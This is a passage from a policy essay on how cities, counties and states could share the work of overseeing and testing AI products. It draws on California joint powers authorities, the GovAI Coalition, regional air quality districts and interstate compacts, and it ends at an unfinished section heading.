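The rule is much less helpful when cities want to regulate companies. California cities can make local rules for health, safety and welfare that do not conflict with state law, but state law leaves little room in the areas that matter most here. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The California Consumer Privacy Act overrides local rules on businesses' collection and sale of personal data. The state's main civil rights statute leaves cities only a narrow role in regulating discrimination in employment and housing. A California city that copied New York City's law on automated hiring tools could therefore expect a lawsuit.

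Cities have more control over AI data centres than over how AI systems behave. Jordan reports that Cleveland recently paused new data centre development while it reviews its zoning rules.

California also allows some local lawyers to sue over unfair business practices. San Francisco's city attorney used this power in August 2024 against websites that generate fake nude images of real people. An authority could probably supply technical evidence for such cases if all its members' lawyers had the power to bring them. But generally only the largest cities' attorneys can do so without a district attorney's consent, so the authority would have few members.

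Adding members can also shrink what an authority may do. Ten cities can jointly make local rules for private landlords because each city has that power. If a school district, which lacks it, joined them, the group could no longer use that power jointly. The cities could avoid this by creating two authorities, a large one to test purchases and a small one to enforce rules.

The opinion also implies that a city authority with excellent testers could not sell its services to the state for enforcing SB 53, because its members have no power to enforce that law. The Legislature could fix this with a short statute, and Lockyer and Summers noted that it could easily have done so for licensing exams. *Creating a Joint Powers Authority in Legislation* (Micheli, 2022) describes a special section for hazardous waste that lets agencies with power to monitor and regulate the waste do so jointly and provide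 specially trained experts. A similar section for AI would be easy to draft, but legislators would first have to give cities some power over AI companies, and recent law has mostly taken such power away.

### Other states

Almost every state has a law on interlocal agreements, which are contracts between local governments. Rosenbaum explains that most of these laws are similar because they derive from model acts that a council of state governments and a federal advisory commission published in the 1950s and 1960s. Texas authorises local governments to contract with one another "to the greatest possible extent", but some states limit cooperation to certain categories, such as facilities and services, which would cover a joint testing team but perhaps not a joint regulator.

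State joint powers laws differ most on whether one government can give another a power that the recipient lacks. Iowa's supreme court has treated joint use of powers that each party holds as valid and attempts to delegate powers as invalid. Courts interpreting the Michigan and Arkansas laws have allowed local governments to transfer powers to one another. In the Michigan case, a body with sole authority to run a payroll transferred that job to another body.

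For AI, a rule letting a member transfer its powers to a joint authority would help where that member has a power the others lack. If a state let only its largest city inspect employers' hiring software, for example, that city might be able to hand the work to the authority under such a rule. The rule would not help where the state has denied the power to every city, as California has with frontier developers.

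### The GovAI Coalition

So far, cities have pooled AI expertise mainly through the GovAI Coalition. San José convened it in November 2023 on a video call with about 50 agencies. The agencies shared concerns about data privacy, governance and how much vendors disclosed, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). The coalition went public in March 2024, and its first publications were an open letter, templates for AI policies and an AI FactSheet (Civic Tech Field Guide, *Government AI Coalition*, 2024).

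Vendors describe their products in the FactSheet, and cities can compare the answers for rival products. The coalition also keeps a registry of vendors' AI products. Companies may join, but the City of San José's *Join the Coalition* excludes them from activities that may involve procurement so that they are not disqualified from bidding later.

Membership in the GovAI Coalition grew quickly because joining was easy. StateTech's *San Jose Approves Its First AI Budget Allocation* (2024) reported 150 member agencies in March 2024 and more than 300 by late June. In slides from August 2025, the coalition counted over 850 agencies and said members had shared more than 50 examples of how governments use AI and submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which other governments can use to buy on the same terms. By April 2026 the coalition had over 900 agencies and 3,000 individual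 members in several countries.

These figures are a better measure of interest than of oversight. Downloading a policy template takes an afternoon, and a FactSheet, like the insurance regulators' questionnaire, contains only the company's own answers. Volunteers did most of the coalition's work, and few could spend weeks testing another organization's chatbot.

On 7 April 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. The city expected federal tax-exempt status to take about nine months, according to *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* in Government Technology, which hosts the coalition's annual summit. San José Spotlight describes a city memo stating that other foundations were interested in giving money but reluctant to do so while the coalition remained a government project. Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's chief information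 officer and a coalition board member, also hoped that paid staff would relieve the volunteers.

The Packard Foundation is paying for the transition with a 12-month grant of $150,000, listed under 2025 in its *City of San Jose*. GovAI Coalition's *Executive Director*, a job advertisement from late summer 2026, offers a salary of $185,000 to $230,000, which is more than the whole grant. The new director will have to raise money, recruit a small team and coordinate more than 600 volunteers. The coalition now operates under the Hopewell Fund, a charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor.

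### Nonprofit or authority

A nonprofit suits the coalition's present work. It can admit universities, companies and foreign governments whether or not they have a power in common, and the coalition's members include a cemetery district in California and a council in New Zealand. A California joint powers authority can admit a private nonprofit only if the Legislature passes a special law. Micheli's sample bill would limit nonprofits to half the seats on the board.

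The funding advantage comes partly from donors' preferences. Foundations can legally give money to governments, and Packard gave its $150,000 to the city itself. As another public body, an authority would probably meet the same reluctance from donors as the city did.

A nonprofit, however, has no public powers. It cannot levy taxes, and it can charge cities only what they agree to pay. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition's board members will serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for particular cities. A city that dislikes the coalition's priorities can complain or leave, but it will have no representative on the board to instruct. The members of a joint powers authority, by contrast, appoint its board, pass its budget and can agree in advance to fund it for several years, which matters when the main cost is a permanent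 team.

Staying independent of vendors is harder for the nonprofit than for an authority. Macasero reports that the nonprofit plans to earn money from events, training and private-sector sponsorship, and the director's advertised duties include seeking corporate sponsors while protecting the coalition's independence. Sponsorship is tolerable for an organisation that writes templates, but it would create a serious conflict of interest if the same organisation tested its sponsors' products and advised 900 agencies on whether to buy them. Vendors could capture an authority too, but an authority can fund itself from members' contributions and is subject to California's open-meetings and public-records laws.

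The nonprofit could write questions and standard contract terms for everyone, and an authority could test products for the cities that pay.

No joint powers authority devoted to AI appears to exist. The coalition's public list of more than 600 agencies includes several joint powers authorities with other purposes, but none with a name that identifies it as an AI authority. This evidence is only suggestive, because an AI authority might not have joined the coalition.

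Some existing authorities could take on the work. These include the California Joint Powers Insurance Authority and several other public risk pools, in which local governments share the cost of claims against them. A pool has a strong reason to examine its members' AI, because it pays when a member's mistake leads to a lawsuit. It could offer cheaper coverage to cities that test AI tools before using them. But it has much less reason to address harms that rarely lead to claims, such as a chatbot giving poor answers in Vietnamese. California's 58 counties also share the CalSAWS system for administering welfare benefits, and they could test any AI in it once for the whole state.

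### Contracts that work like laws

Legal scholars have mostly debated whether interlocal agreements are a good substitute for regional government. Supporters see them as a politically acceptable way for local governments to work together without merging. Critics, including Laurie Reynolds, object to "selective regionalism", in which prosperous places choose one another as partners and leave the poorest out. That objection applies strongly to AI oversight, since a town with no computer staff needs a shared team most and has the least to contribute. Letting non-members buy individual reviews would help, although the poorest towns might still need a subsidy.

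Rosenbaum makes a different criticism, that interlocal agreements often work as laws but escape the scrutiny laws receive. The article's main example is the Blueprint Intergovernmental Agency, which Tallahassee and the surrounding county created by contract. The agency oversees hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure spending and put $27 million towards repairing a college football stadium. When a lawsuit accused it of breaking Florida's open-government rules, it argued that it did not have to follow them. Its founding contracts allow it to create further agencies by contract.

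Many states require local governments to file these agreements where the public can find them, but Rosenbaum found that officials often ignore the rule. Tulsa had filed only one agreement with the county clerk in ten years, although it had apparently signed many. Zachary Spicer's study of Ontario agreements, which Rosenbaum cites, gave them very low scores for public access and accountability. Residents who do find an agreement may not be able to enforce it, because courts seldom treat the public as having rights under it. Rosenbaum relies largely on individual cases and searches of particular registries, which show that the rules fail in several states but not how often.

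Rosenbaum accepts that these agreements are useful and often essential, and wants to bring them into public view rather than abolish them. One objection is that Rosenbaum's argument fits an agency like Blueprint, which decides how to spend public money, much better than it fits a technical service. If an AI authority only reports that a translation tool makes errors in 6% of sentences, each council still decides in a public meeting whether to buy it. Residents would then have more information than if their city had bought the tool on the strength of a sales presentation.

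A town joins a joint AI testing authority because nobody on its staff can judge AI, so it will probably buy what the authority approves and reject what it does not. The authority's pass mark would then work as a rule for every member, even though no council had voted on it. Members could prevent this by having each council adopt its own pass marks, such as the highest error rate it will accept in a system that translates emergency calls, and by requiring the authority to publish its results and methods.

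## Regional air quality districts as a model

A regional air quality district is a public agency that regulates air pollution across several counties or parts of counties. It writes rules, tests emissions and penalises companies, and local politicians hold most of the seats on its board. It is one of the closest American examples of small governments sharing a technical regulator with power over private business. A joint powers authority can use only the powers that its members already hold, but California's air quality districts are not limited in this way because the state legislature gives them their powers directly.

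### Smog and county lines

On 26 July 1943, smoke and fumes cut visibility in downtown Los Angeles to three blocks. City officials blamed a plant that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and public pressure closed it for a time, but the smog continued. *The Southland's War on Smog* (1997), a history by the South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD), which now covers the area, dates the first attempts at control to 1945. The county and the City of Los Angeles each banned dense smoke that year, while the county's other 45 cities did little or nothing.

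The Los Angeles Times hired Raymond Tucker, an air pollution expert from St. Louis. Tucker concluded that smog came from many sources, and that a county and 46 cities working separately could not control smog that spread across the region. He recommended one county agency with broad powers. Oil companies and the Chamber of Commerce fought the plan, partly because it introduced permits. The League of California Cities supported it, even though it moved power from cities to the county, and only one legislator voted against the bill. Los Angeles County activated its district on 14 October 1947, and by the end of the year every major industry needed a permit.

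The new agency did not know what smog was made of. It targeted smoke and within a few years cut the dust falling on the area by two-thirds, but people's eyes still stung. In 1952 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, announced that smog's main ingredient was ozone, which forms when sunlight acts on fumes from refineries and car exhaust. Business leaders replied that the ozone came down from the stratosphere and blew in from the ocean. Two years later a research institute funded by oil companies found little ozone offshore on Catalina Island, which disproved that theory.

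AI testers also disagree about how to measure many harms. The Los Angeles case suggests that an agency can start before the science is settled, as long as it keeps measuring and can change its target.

Orange County set up its own district in 1950, and Riverside and San Bernardino counties followed in 1957. Four agencies then regulated one basin, where mountains and still air trap pollution. San Bernardino could not inspect a refinery in Los Angeles, which had less reason to pay for cleaner air in San Bernardino. The counties eventually combined their agencies in a Southern California district, and on 1 February 1977 the South Coast AQMD replaced it under the state's Lewis Air Quality Management Act.

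In its findings for the South Coast, which FindLaw reproduces, the Legislature justified a single basinwide agency on geographic grounds and did not recount the failures of the old agencies. It described the basin as "a geographical entity not reflected by political boundaries" and said pollution was worst in the foothill towns and around Riverside and San Bernardino, which trap emissions from elsewhere. It wanted the agency to be governed largely by city and county representatives. The Legislature amended these findings in 1987, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 40402* (2026), so the wording may differ from what legislators approved at the time of the merger.

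Merging the counties moved the boundary problem but did not end it. The Legislature found that part of the pollution in the neighbouring Mojave Desert came from upwind districts (Justia, *Health and Safety Code Section 41200*, 2010).

### From a rule to a penalty

The federal Clean Air Act requires regions to meet national health standards for pollutants such as ozone and fine particles. The South Coast district measures these pollutants at 36 monitoring stations, models how emissions will change and writes a plan for meeting the standards. According to South Coast AQMD's *Budget Fiscal Year 2024-2025*, staff turn the plan into rules by researching the available technology, inspecting affected businesses, estimating the costs and typically holding public meetings for a year or more. The board then votes on the rules at a public hearing.

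Companies need a permit to build, alter or operate polluting equipment. Engineers attach conditions, such as a limit on how much fuel a boiler may burn, and inspectors later check them. Districts can also require the owner of almost any pollution source, apart from private cars, to supply the data needed to estimate its emissions, according to Justia's *Health and Safety Code Section 40700-40724.7* (2010). The five-state AI unit in the earlier example had no such power and needed a member's subpoena.

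When records are not enough, a crew does a source test, putting a probe into the smokestack while the equipment is running to measure what comes out. Private laboratories do many of these tests at the company's expense, using approved methods, and district staff review the results. South Coast's AQ-SPEC programme also tests air sensors in the laboratory and outdoors and publishes the results, according to South Coast AQMD's *Hybrid Governing Board Meeting* (2026). Of all the district's work, this programme most closely resembles a shared AI evaluation unit, because the sensors are commercial products and the results are useful far outside Los Angeles.

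A company that cannot comply, perhaps because its pollution filter has broken, can ask for a variance, which is temporary permission to operate outside a rule. A hearing board, separate from the board that writes the rules, decides whether to grant it. The company must show, among other things, that the cause is beyond its reasonable control and that immediate compliance would close the business or unreasonably take its property. The hearing board can attach conditions and a deadline. For AI, a similar panel could let a hospital keep using a flawed scheduling tool for a few weeks while the vendor fixes it.

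If a company breaks a rule without a variance, the district's lawyers negotiate a penalty or sue. State law sets maximum daily penalties, which are higher for negligent or deliberate violations. The general counsel reports penalties and lawsuits to the board every month, so the public can see whether the district is enforcing its rules.

State and federal regulators check the district's work. The district must file each new rule with the California Air Resources Board (CARB) within 30 days. CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also review the district's plan, and once the EPA has approved it, the EPA or any citizen can enforce its requirements against a polluter. If a region has no adequate plan, the Clean Air Act allows sanctions including the loss of key federal funds and tougher conditions for new industry. The EPA can also write a plan itself, and CARB can take over the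 powers of a district that fails to do its job.

### Paying for a thousand staff

The budget before the South Coast board in May 2026 proposed spending $225.2 million in 2026-27 and raising most fees by 3.2%. Two years earlier the district budgeted for 1,008 posts, including 176 in engineering and permits, 170 in compliance, 167 in monitoring and analysis and 32 in its legal office. Factories and other fixed sources were due to supply 59% of its revenue, mostly through permit and emission fees. The proposed 2026-27 spending comes to about $13 for each of the region's roughly 17 million residents, more than 40 times the cost per resident of the modest AI testing team in the earlier example. Most of that money pays for work other than testing, so a full regulator costs far more than a laboratory.

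Part of the fee income depends on how much companies pollute. According to South Coast AQMD's *AQMD Regulation III*, industrial plants in 2009 paid by the ton for most pollutants once they released more than four tons a year. The fee gives companies a reason to cut emissions, but the district's income falls when they do.

In 1992 fees covered about 70% of South Coast AQMD's $113 million budget, and the district planned to cut staff because the recession was reducing fee revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dwindling Revenue Forces AQMD to Reduce Its Staff*. The Los Angeles Times' *Diamond Bar : AQMD to Eliminate 120 Jobs* later reported that the staff had fallen from 1,163 to 915, with about 120 more jobs at risk. The district's spokesman blamed a budget freeze imposed by the Legislature and falling emission fees as businesses complied with the rules. The Legislature had also limited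 the district's power to charge fees. South Coast AQMD's *Draft Fiscal Year 2009-10 Budget and Work Program* (2009) still provided for only 839 posts. After inflation, permit fees brought in 8% less in 2023-24 than in 1991-92, although the region still violated the federal ozone standard.

Fees can also lag behind costs because the politicians who set them would rather not raise them. Santa Barbara County's air pollution control district (APCD) raised fees only in line with inflation for decades, and in 2023-24 they covered 47% of the cost of the programmes they were supposed to fund (Santa Barbara County APCD, 2026). Its board has since set a target of 85% and is raising fees by 12% a year. It cannot go much faster, because state law limits the total annual increase in permit fees to 15% (San Diego County APCD, 2025).

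### Eight counties in the San Joaquin Valley

The San Joaquin Valley, a farming region in central California, has mountains that trap pollution, as Los Angeles does. Eight counties there each ran their own air agency until 1991, when they formed a unified district. The California Clean Air Act of 1988 had just imposed stricter planning requirements, and state legislators were pressing for a single valley agency. The counties merged by agreement, but they had good reason to expect that the state would merge them if they refused.

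Justia's *2005 California Health and Safety Code Sections 40600-40608* (2005) describes a merged district with one staff, one budget, one fee schedule and one official responsible for every permit. Its rules bound all eight counties. The district also enforced permits issued by the agencies it replaced, so companies remained regulated during the merger.

The valley district kept some local access through three hearing boards, which serve the north, centre and south under identical policies, so a company doesn't have to cross the valley to ask for a variance. In 2005 each county had one seat on the governing board and the cities had three, one of them reserved for a city with fewer than 20,000 people. The board has since grown to 15 members, including five city representatives and two appointees of the governor, according to the San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *About The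 District*.

State law also provides for a successor agency if the unified district ceases to exist. This presumably discourages counties from leaving, since they could end up in another regional body with less say over its design. Members of a voluntary AI unit don't face this risk, because nothing would replace the unit if a large member's departure ended it.

The merged agency now distributes far more money than it collects from industry. It expects $24.0 million in permit fees in 2026-27 (San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District, 2026) and has about $311.7 million to distribute for cutting emissions (San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District, *2026-27 Recommended Budget*, 2026). Most of its funding goes directly to businesses and residents as grants. A small county would struggle to administer sums like these, so counties also benefit from sharing grant management.

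### Districts with a handful of staff

Most of California never consolidated to this extent. The state has 35 districts, and California HVIP's *List of small and medium-sized air districts* (2022) classes 21 of them as small. Many cover a single rural county. Staffing varies widely among districts in the most recent figures, which date from 2024 to 2026.

| District | Staff posts | Area covered |
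|---|---|---|
| South Coast | 1,008 | Orange County and parts of three others |
| San Diego County | 178 | One county |
| Santa Barbara County | 34 | One county |
| El Dorado County | 9 | One county |
| Antelope Valley | 6 | North-eastern part of Los Angeles County |

San Diego's staff inspect about 4,000 permit holders more than 16,000 times a year, according to San Diego County APCD (2026). El Dorado's nine staff members issue permits, inspect sites, control dust from natural asbestos, enforce limits on outdoor burning and answer complaints around the clock. The district's budget is $8.6 million, none of it from the county's general revenue, according to El Dorado County.

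Antelope Valley left the South Coast district in 1997 and has its own district, Antelope Valley AQMD. For many years the new district hired the neighbouring Mojave Desert district to run its operations. It now has six posts, one of them vacant, and buys administrative and technical services from the City of Lancaster. It budgeted for $5.2 million of revenue in the 2026 fiscal year, with 58% expected from the state and 33% from permit fees. A formally independent district can therefore depend heavily on other governments for staff and money.

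The state also does much of the technical work that such an office could not afford. CARB sets the standards for classes of industrial equipment that emit toxic substances, and local districts must enforce them or adopt standards at least as strict. CARB also handles most vehicle regulation and runs monitoring stations in many rural areas. The 2010 code required it to cover half the cost of extra local monitors for toxic pollutants. Larger districts help too. Sacramento's administers federal grants for other districts, according to Sacramento Metropolitan AQMD's *Budget and Personnel Committee Meeting* (2025).

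Small air districts suggest a different model for AI oversight than the South Coast merger does. A state laboratory could design the tests and set the technical standards, while a county office with a few staff handled complaints, inspected local users of AI and brought cases. This would suit hiring and tenant-screening software better than frontier models, since the local office would have records to inspect. The state would have to be willing to pay for the testing and standards work, as California does for air quality.

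### How much of the cleaner air to credit to merger

Los Angeles recorded its highest ozone level, 0.68 parts per million, in 1955. Peak levels have since fallen by more than three-quarters, although the region's population more than tripled between the late 1940s and 2020 and the number of vehicles grew sixfold. The basin still exceeded the current federal ozone standard on 115 days in 2023, down from 130 in 2021, and ozone levels have barely changed in the past decade.

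The San Joaquin Valley district reports a similar improvement. The valley violated the old hourly ozone standard 281 times in 1996, seven times in 2012 and not at all in 2013. The share of winter days with too many fine particles fell from 39% in 2002-03 to 3% in 2025-26. These figures come from the district's own summaries, but the EPA has confirmed that the valley met several older standards. The valley still fails the newer ozone standards, and the district expects it to meet the strictest of them in 2037.

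The merger does not explain all of this, because some of the biggest changes had other causes. Jeb Stuart, who ran the South Coast district from 1976 to 1986, called the catalytic converter "the top measure" against smog. New cars had to have one from the 1975 model year, two years before the district opened, and no county agency had the power to require it. Cleaner petrol and subsidies for cleaner engines also helped. The cut in dustfall was largely the work of a single county's agency in the decade after 1947.

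Comparing pollution levels across districts is a poor way to judge their regulators, because geography affects the results so strongly. According to the San Joaquin Valley district, the Los Angeles area emits about ten times as much pollution as the valley, yet its air is only marginally worse. The San Francisco Bay Area emits about six times as much as the valley and has much better air. The valley's regulators would therefore look terrible in such a comparison whatever they did.

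A fairer test would track emissions from refineries and factories, the sources that districts control, before and after each merger and compare them with emissions from similar plants in counties that stayed separate. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of changing regulators from that of new rules introduced at the same time, as happened in the valley after 1988. Cost is just as hard to judge, because a merged agency usually takes on new duties. There is good evidence that regional agencies can run a demanding technical programme for decades, but it does not show how much worse separate agencies would have done.

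### One seat on a 13-member board

Four members of the South Coast board are county supervisors and six represent cities. The governor, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint the other three. Local politicians therefore hold ten of the 13 seats, as the Legislature intended.

In December 2015 the board rejected its staff's plan for cutting nitrogen oxide emissions from refineries and other large plants. It adopted a weaker version that the oil industry supported. Early in 2016 a Republican council member from Lake Forest replaced the Democratic mayor of Santa Ana as the representative of Orange County's cities, which gave Republicans a majority. On 4 March the board voted 7-6 in a closed session to dismiss Barry Wallerstein, its executive officer since 1997.

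Members of the new majority wanted the district to give more weight to jobs and the cost to business. Environmental groups thought the district was falling under the influence of the companies it regulated, and sued over the December decision. Kevin de León, the Democratic leader of the state Senate, proposed adding three state appointees to the board, but the bill failed in the Assembly that August.

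Both sides had a case. Elected officials are entitled to weigh cleaner air against its cost, and the Legislature had chosen a board of local politicians to do so. But the cities of one county had changed the balance of a board that regulated air for about 17 million people, most of whom had no say in that appointment. If the county had had its own agency, the change would have affected only that county.

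The state eventually used its own authority in a 2017 law that required districts to speed up pollution controls at large plants covered by California's greenhouse gas market, and the board began to phase out the emissions-trading programme at the centre of the dispute. The programme's monitoring rules still existed in May 2026, when the staff asked the board to consider amending them.

One protection did work in 2015. The staff had published their own proposal, so anyone could see how far the board departed from it. A shared AI unit could copy this by publishing its test results before its board votes on how to respond, and by requiring the board to vote in public and give its reasons before dismissing the chief tester. Neither measure could stop the board from cutting the unit's budget.

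### Refineries, cars and AI models

An air quality district can inspect a refinery within its borders and refuse it a permit to operate. A frontier model may run in a data centre in another state while people use it in every county, so a regional agency would have nothing to inspect and little it could refuse to permit.

Cars are a closer comparison to frontier AI. A few manufacturers make them, and they are sold everywhere and driven across county lines. Air districts have very little power over how cars are built. Under the Clean Air Act, states generally cannot set emission limits for new cars, although California can seek permission to do so and other states can copy its rules. Congress revoked several of these permissions in 2025. The largest single reduction in smog came from governments big enough to set conditions for selling a product. That is a reason to test frontier models at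 the state or national level, and to doubt that a group of counties could do it.

The South Coast district cannot set standards for trucks, so it influences their emissions indirectly by regulating the warehouses they serve. Warehouse operators must either earn credit for measures that reduce truck pollution or pay a fee, which the district plans to spend on cutting emissions. A regional AI regulator could similarly set duties for the hospitals, landlords and employers that use AI in its territory, for example to keep records of decisions or buy only tested products. The state would have to grant it that power, and vendors would probably argue that the rule indirectly regulated their products.

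Measurement is a harder problem. A ton of nitrogen oxides is the same in Riverside and Anaheim, and a second crew can repeat the test. But as the hiring example showed, five states can look at the same rejection rates and disagree about whether anything is wrong. Air regulators also have monitoring stations, which measure pollution from all sources and so provide a check on the regulator. Regulators have no equivalent for unfair rejections by software. Complaints, incident reports and random checks of past decisions would give a partial picture, but a rise in complaints could mean more harm or more awareness.

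AI products also change faster than boilers do. An air permit can last for years because the company needs permission before it alters the equipment. A software vendor may change a model several times a year, so a test from last spring may not apply to the current version. Requiring notice of major updates would help, though vendors would dispute what counts as major. Another approach is to require continuing monitoring and record-keeping in addition to a permit, as South Coast does for large plants. The AI equivalent would be logs that show how each version treated the people it assessed.

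Charging industry for oversight still makes sense for AI, but South Coast's experience suggests that the fee should not be tied to the measured harm. Income from a charge on each biased decision would shrink as vendors improved, while the cost of checking them stayed the same. An annual fee based on a company's revenue or on how many people its system assesses would be steadier, and the law should adjust it for inflation so that a board does not have to vote on every increase.

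The air districts' shared laboratory is a good model for AI oversight, and an AI laboratory could serve members that are far apart. Air districts had an obvious membership, because everyone in a basin breathes the same air. For AI, the natural partners are governments with similar laws and the same vendors, so it is harder to explain to a town why it should join, and easier for the town to leave.

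Air districts work under binding Clean Air Act standards, and a region that falls short can lose federal money. No federal law yet sets a comparable standard for AI systems, so if a regional AI board weakened its rules under pressure from a large employer, no federal agency could reject the change. A state could fill part of the gap by setting minimum duties, reviewing the board's rules and keeping the right to take over its cases.

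## Interstate compacts and federal preemption

A state legislature can place several counties under one regulator, as California did with its air quality districts, but it cannot do the same across state lines. States that want a joint body with legal powers usually write an interstate compact, a binding agreement that each of them enacts as law. A compact could give a shared AI evaluation unit permanent funding and a way to demand records in every member state. The five states in the hiring-software example had neither. But a compact takes years to set up, and Congress is considering bills that would preempt some state regulation of AI.

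### How states make a compact

The Council of State Governments' database lists 270 compacts, according to the *Interstate Compacts* chapter of *Every Vote Equal*, a book that promotes a compact on presidential elections. About half of all compacts create a commission to run them. Existing state agencies ran compacts until 1921, when New York and New Jersey set up a separate body to develop their shared port. That body now runs three airports and the main bridges and tunnels between the two states.

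A group of state officials usually drafts the text of a compact, often with help from the Council of State Governments or a professional association. The legislature of each joining state then has to pass the same text. A compact is a contract, so a state that changes an important term has made a new offer instead of accepting the old one. The text also sets the number of states that must join before it takes effect. After that, governors typically appoint the commissioners, who hire staff, adopt rules and agree on a budget. Many commissions rely on annual payments from their members, while those that run bridges or ports can fund themselves from their own revenue.

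The minimum number of members matters a great deal for a body with high fixed costs. In the earlier example of governments sharing a $3 million testing team, five members would pay an average of $0.96 million each. If the compact took effect with only two, they would pay $1.95 million each. A high threshold protects the first states to join but takes longer to reach.

| Compact | Final text | Members needed | Threshold reached | Work began |
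|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance products | 2003 | 26 states, or states with over 40% of premiums | 2006 | 2007 |
| Medical licences | 2014 | 7 states | 2015 | 2017 |
| Nursing licences (revised version) | 2015 | 26 states | 2017 | 2018 |

These three compacts took roughly three to four years to go from final text to first use, not counting drafting. The medical compact reached its seven-member threshold within a year but took about two more years to start processing licences, so even an easy threshold does not ensure a quick start. Less popular subjects take longer. Negotiators finished the Colorado River Compact in 1922, and it took effect in 1929.

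If drafters finished an AI compact in 2027, its commission might run its first test in about 2030. By then the products that worried legislators would be several generations old, so the compact would have to describe the commission's job broadly and let its staff choose the tests.

### A contract that binds later legislatures

A compact is much more binding than the memoranda that attorneys general and privacy regulators sign. The Constitution bars states from passing laws that impair contracts, and a compact overrides a member's conflicting statutes, including later ones. Under the Columbia River Compact of 1915, for example, Washington and Oregon each need the other's approval to change fishing laws on the river they share.

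Drafters can choose how much power a compact gives its commission. Advisory compacts create commissions that only study problems and recommend solutions, and Every Vote Equal calls them the weakest and least important kind of compact. A commission can have different powers over different subjects. The commission that New York, New Jersey and Connecticut set up to control water pollution can regulate pollution in tidal waters but can only monitor air quality. An AI commission could similarly test every kind of product and have stronger powers over one or two.

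Some compacts exist mainly to share something expensive. Southern states created an education compact so that each would not have to maintain its own graduate and professional schools. The case for a shared evaluation unit is similar.

### When Congress has to agree

The Constitution says that no state may enter into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without Congress's consent. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary dispute, the Supreme Court read this to require consent only for agreements that increase states' political power in a way that could interfere with federal supremacy. A literal reading would cover even a memorandum between two highway departments. The Court also held that Congress can consent implicitly, and that it had done so in this case by treating the agreed line as the border for tax, court and election purposes.

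*U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) applied this test to a body much like a shared evaluation unit. The commission's auditors examine a company's books once on behalf of several states, and each state then applies its own tax law to the findings. Companies facing audits argued that the compact was void because Congress had never approved it.

The Supreme Court upheld the compact mainly because members gained no power they lacked separately, the commission could not impose its rules on a state that rejected them, and any state could leave whenever it liked. In states that adopted the relevant article, the commission could also ask the courts to make a company produce records.

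Every Vote Equal reports that fifteen states and the District of Columbia have enacted the tax compact. Eight more states help pay for the commission, and another 26 take part in particular programmes, such as audits. A compact can serve many states that are unwilling to join it fully, which would suit a shared AI laboratory.

An AI commission that tested products, reported to its members and left penalties to them would probably not need Congress's consent either. A commission with power to license frontier developers or block a model's release would be more likely to need it. Federal officials treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, so a group of states that controlled it would look much more like a rival to federal authority than a team of tax auditors does.

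Congressional consent has benefits even when it is optional. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), a prisoner in Pennsylvania demanded a hearing before the state handed him over to New Jersey for trial under an interstate agreement on prisoners. The Supreme Court held that Congress's consent had turned the agreement into federal law, since Congress could have legislated on the subject itself. Congress had given that consent in a 1934 act that approved crime-control compacts in advance.

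Federal status would let an AI commission's rules override conflicting state law. It would also help states answer the charge that they were burdening interstate commerce, because Congress can permit burdens that states could not otherwise impose. But Congress can delay its approval and attach conditions. It approved the Columbia River Compact three years after Oregon and Washington enacted it.

### One filing for more than forty states

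The main American example of shared technical review is the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission. Before it opened, a life insurer had to get the same policy approved state by state, under different rules. Insurers wanted a single filing. *Every Vote Equal* lists the commission's compact among those that an industry sponsored, and notes that industries sometimes back compacts to avoid federal regulation.

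More than 40 states have joined the commission, but California and New York have long stayed out. It covers life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care insurance. An insurer submits a product electronically, and a staff of roughly a dozen, including actuaries, checks its wording and calculations against the commission's more than 100 uniform standards. The commission aims to decide within 60 days. Once it approves the product, the insurer can sell it in every member state named in the filing. State insurance departments still handle complaints and investigate how companies treat customers.

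Filing fees pay for most of the commission's work, so members do not have to fund it each year. But the fees grew slowly, and the commission borrowed from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to cover its early costs. An AI commission that planned to rely on company fees would need a similar loan or a grant.

The commission adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. A member state can opt out by passing a law, or its regulator can opt out by giving prompt notice and finding that the standard would not reasonably protect the state's residents. Some states have used opt-outs to keep control of long-term care insurance, where premium increases can provoke a political backlash.

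The insurance commission is good evidence that dozens of states will rely on one small technical staff. It is weaker evidence for pooling the testing of AI systems, because its staff review documents, and an approved insurance policy, unlike a hiring tool, works the same way for every buyer. The commission is therefore a better precedent for auditing AI developers' safety frameworks than for testing AI systems.

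Insurers cannot sell a policy without approval, so they have a strong reason to file and pay. Most AI vendors need no approval and would want something in return for filing and paying, such as one filing that replaced several. Membership could also be a problem, because California and New York, which have two of the three frontier AI laws, stayed out of the insurance compact.

### When a commission's rule meets a state statute

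A dispute over a life insurance policy in Colorado exposed a legal weakness in the insurance commission's powers. The policy followed the commission's standard, which let insurers refuse to pay if the policyholder died by suicide within two years, but a Colorado statute limited that exclusion to one year. When the policyholder died by suicide in the second year, Amica Life refused to pay the beneficiary, and a federal appeals court asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the commission's standard could override the statute.

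In *Amica Life v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the legislature may not give an interstate agency the power to override state statutes by regulation. Congress had never consented to the insurance compact, so the agency's standard did not have the force of federal law and could not preempt the state statute.

An AI commission could run into the same problem. In the earlier hiring example, the software passed older applicants at 76% of the rate for younger ones. Suppose a commission accepted anything above 75%, while a member's statute required at least 80%. An employer might rely on the commission's approval, but under the Colorado ruling the statute would still apply, and a rejected applicant could sue.

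The decision binds only Colorado, and other state courts may allow more delegation. But a company that wanted one answer for ten states would have to plan for the strictest court among them. The safest solution is to limit the commission to methods, such as sample sizes and the format of logs, and leave legal limits to each legislature. Members that wanted a common limit could write it into the compact itself, because the legislatures would then have chosen it. Consent from Congress would help, but an AI commission should not count on getting it.

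### Leaving

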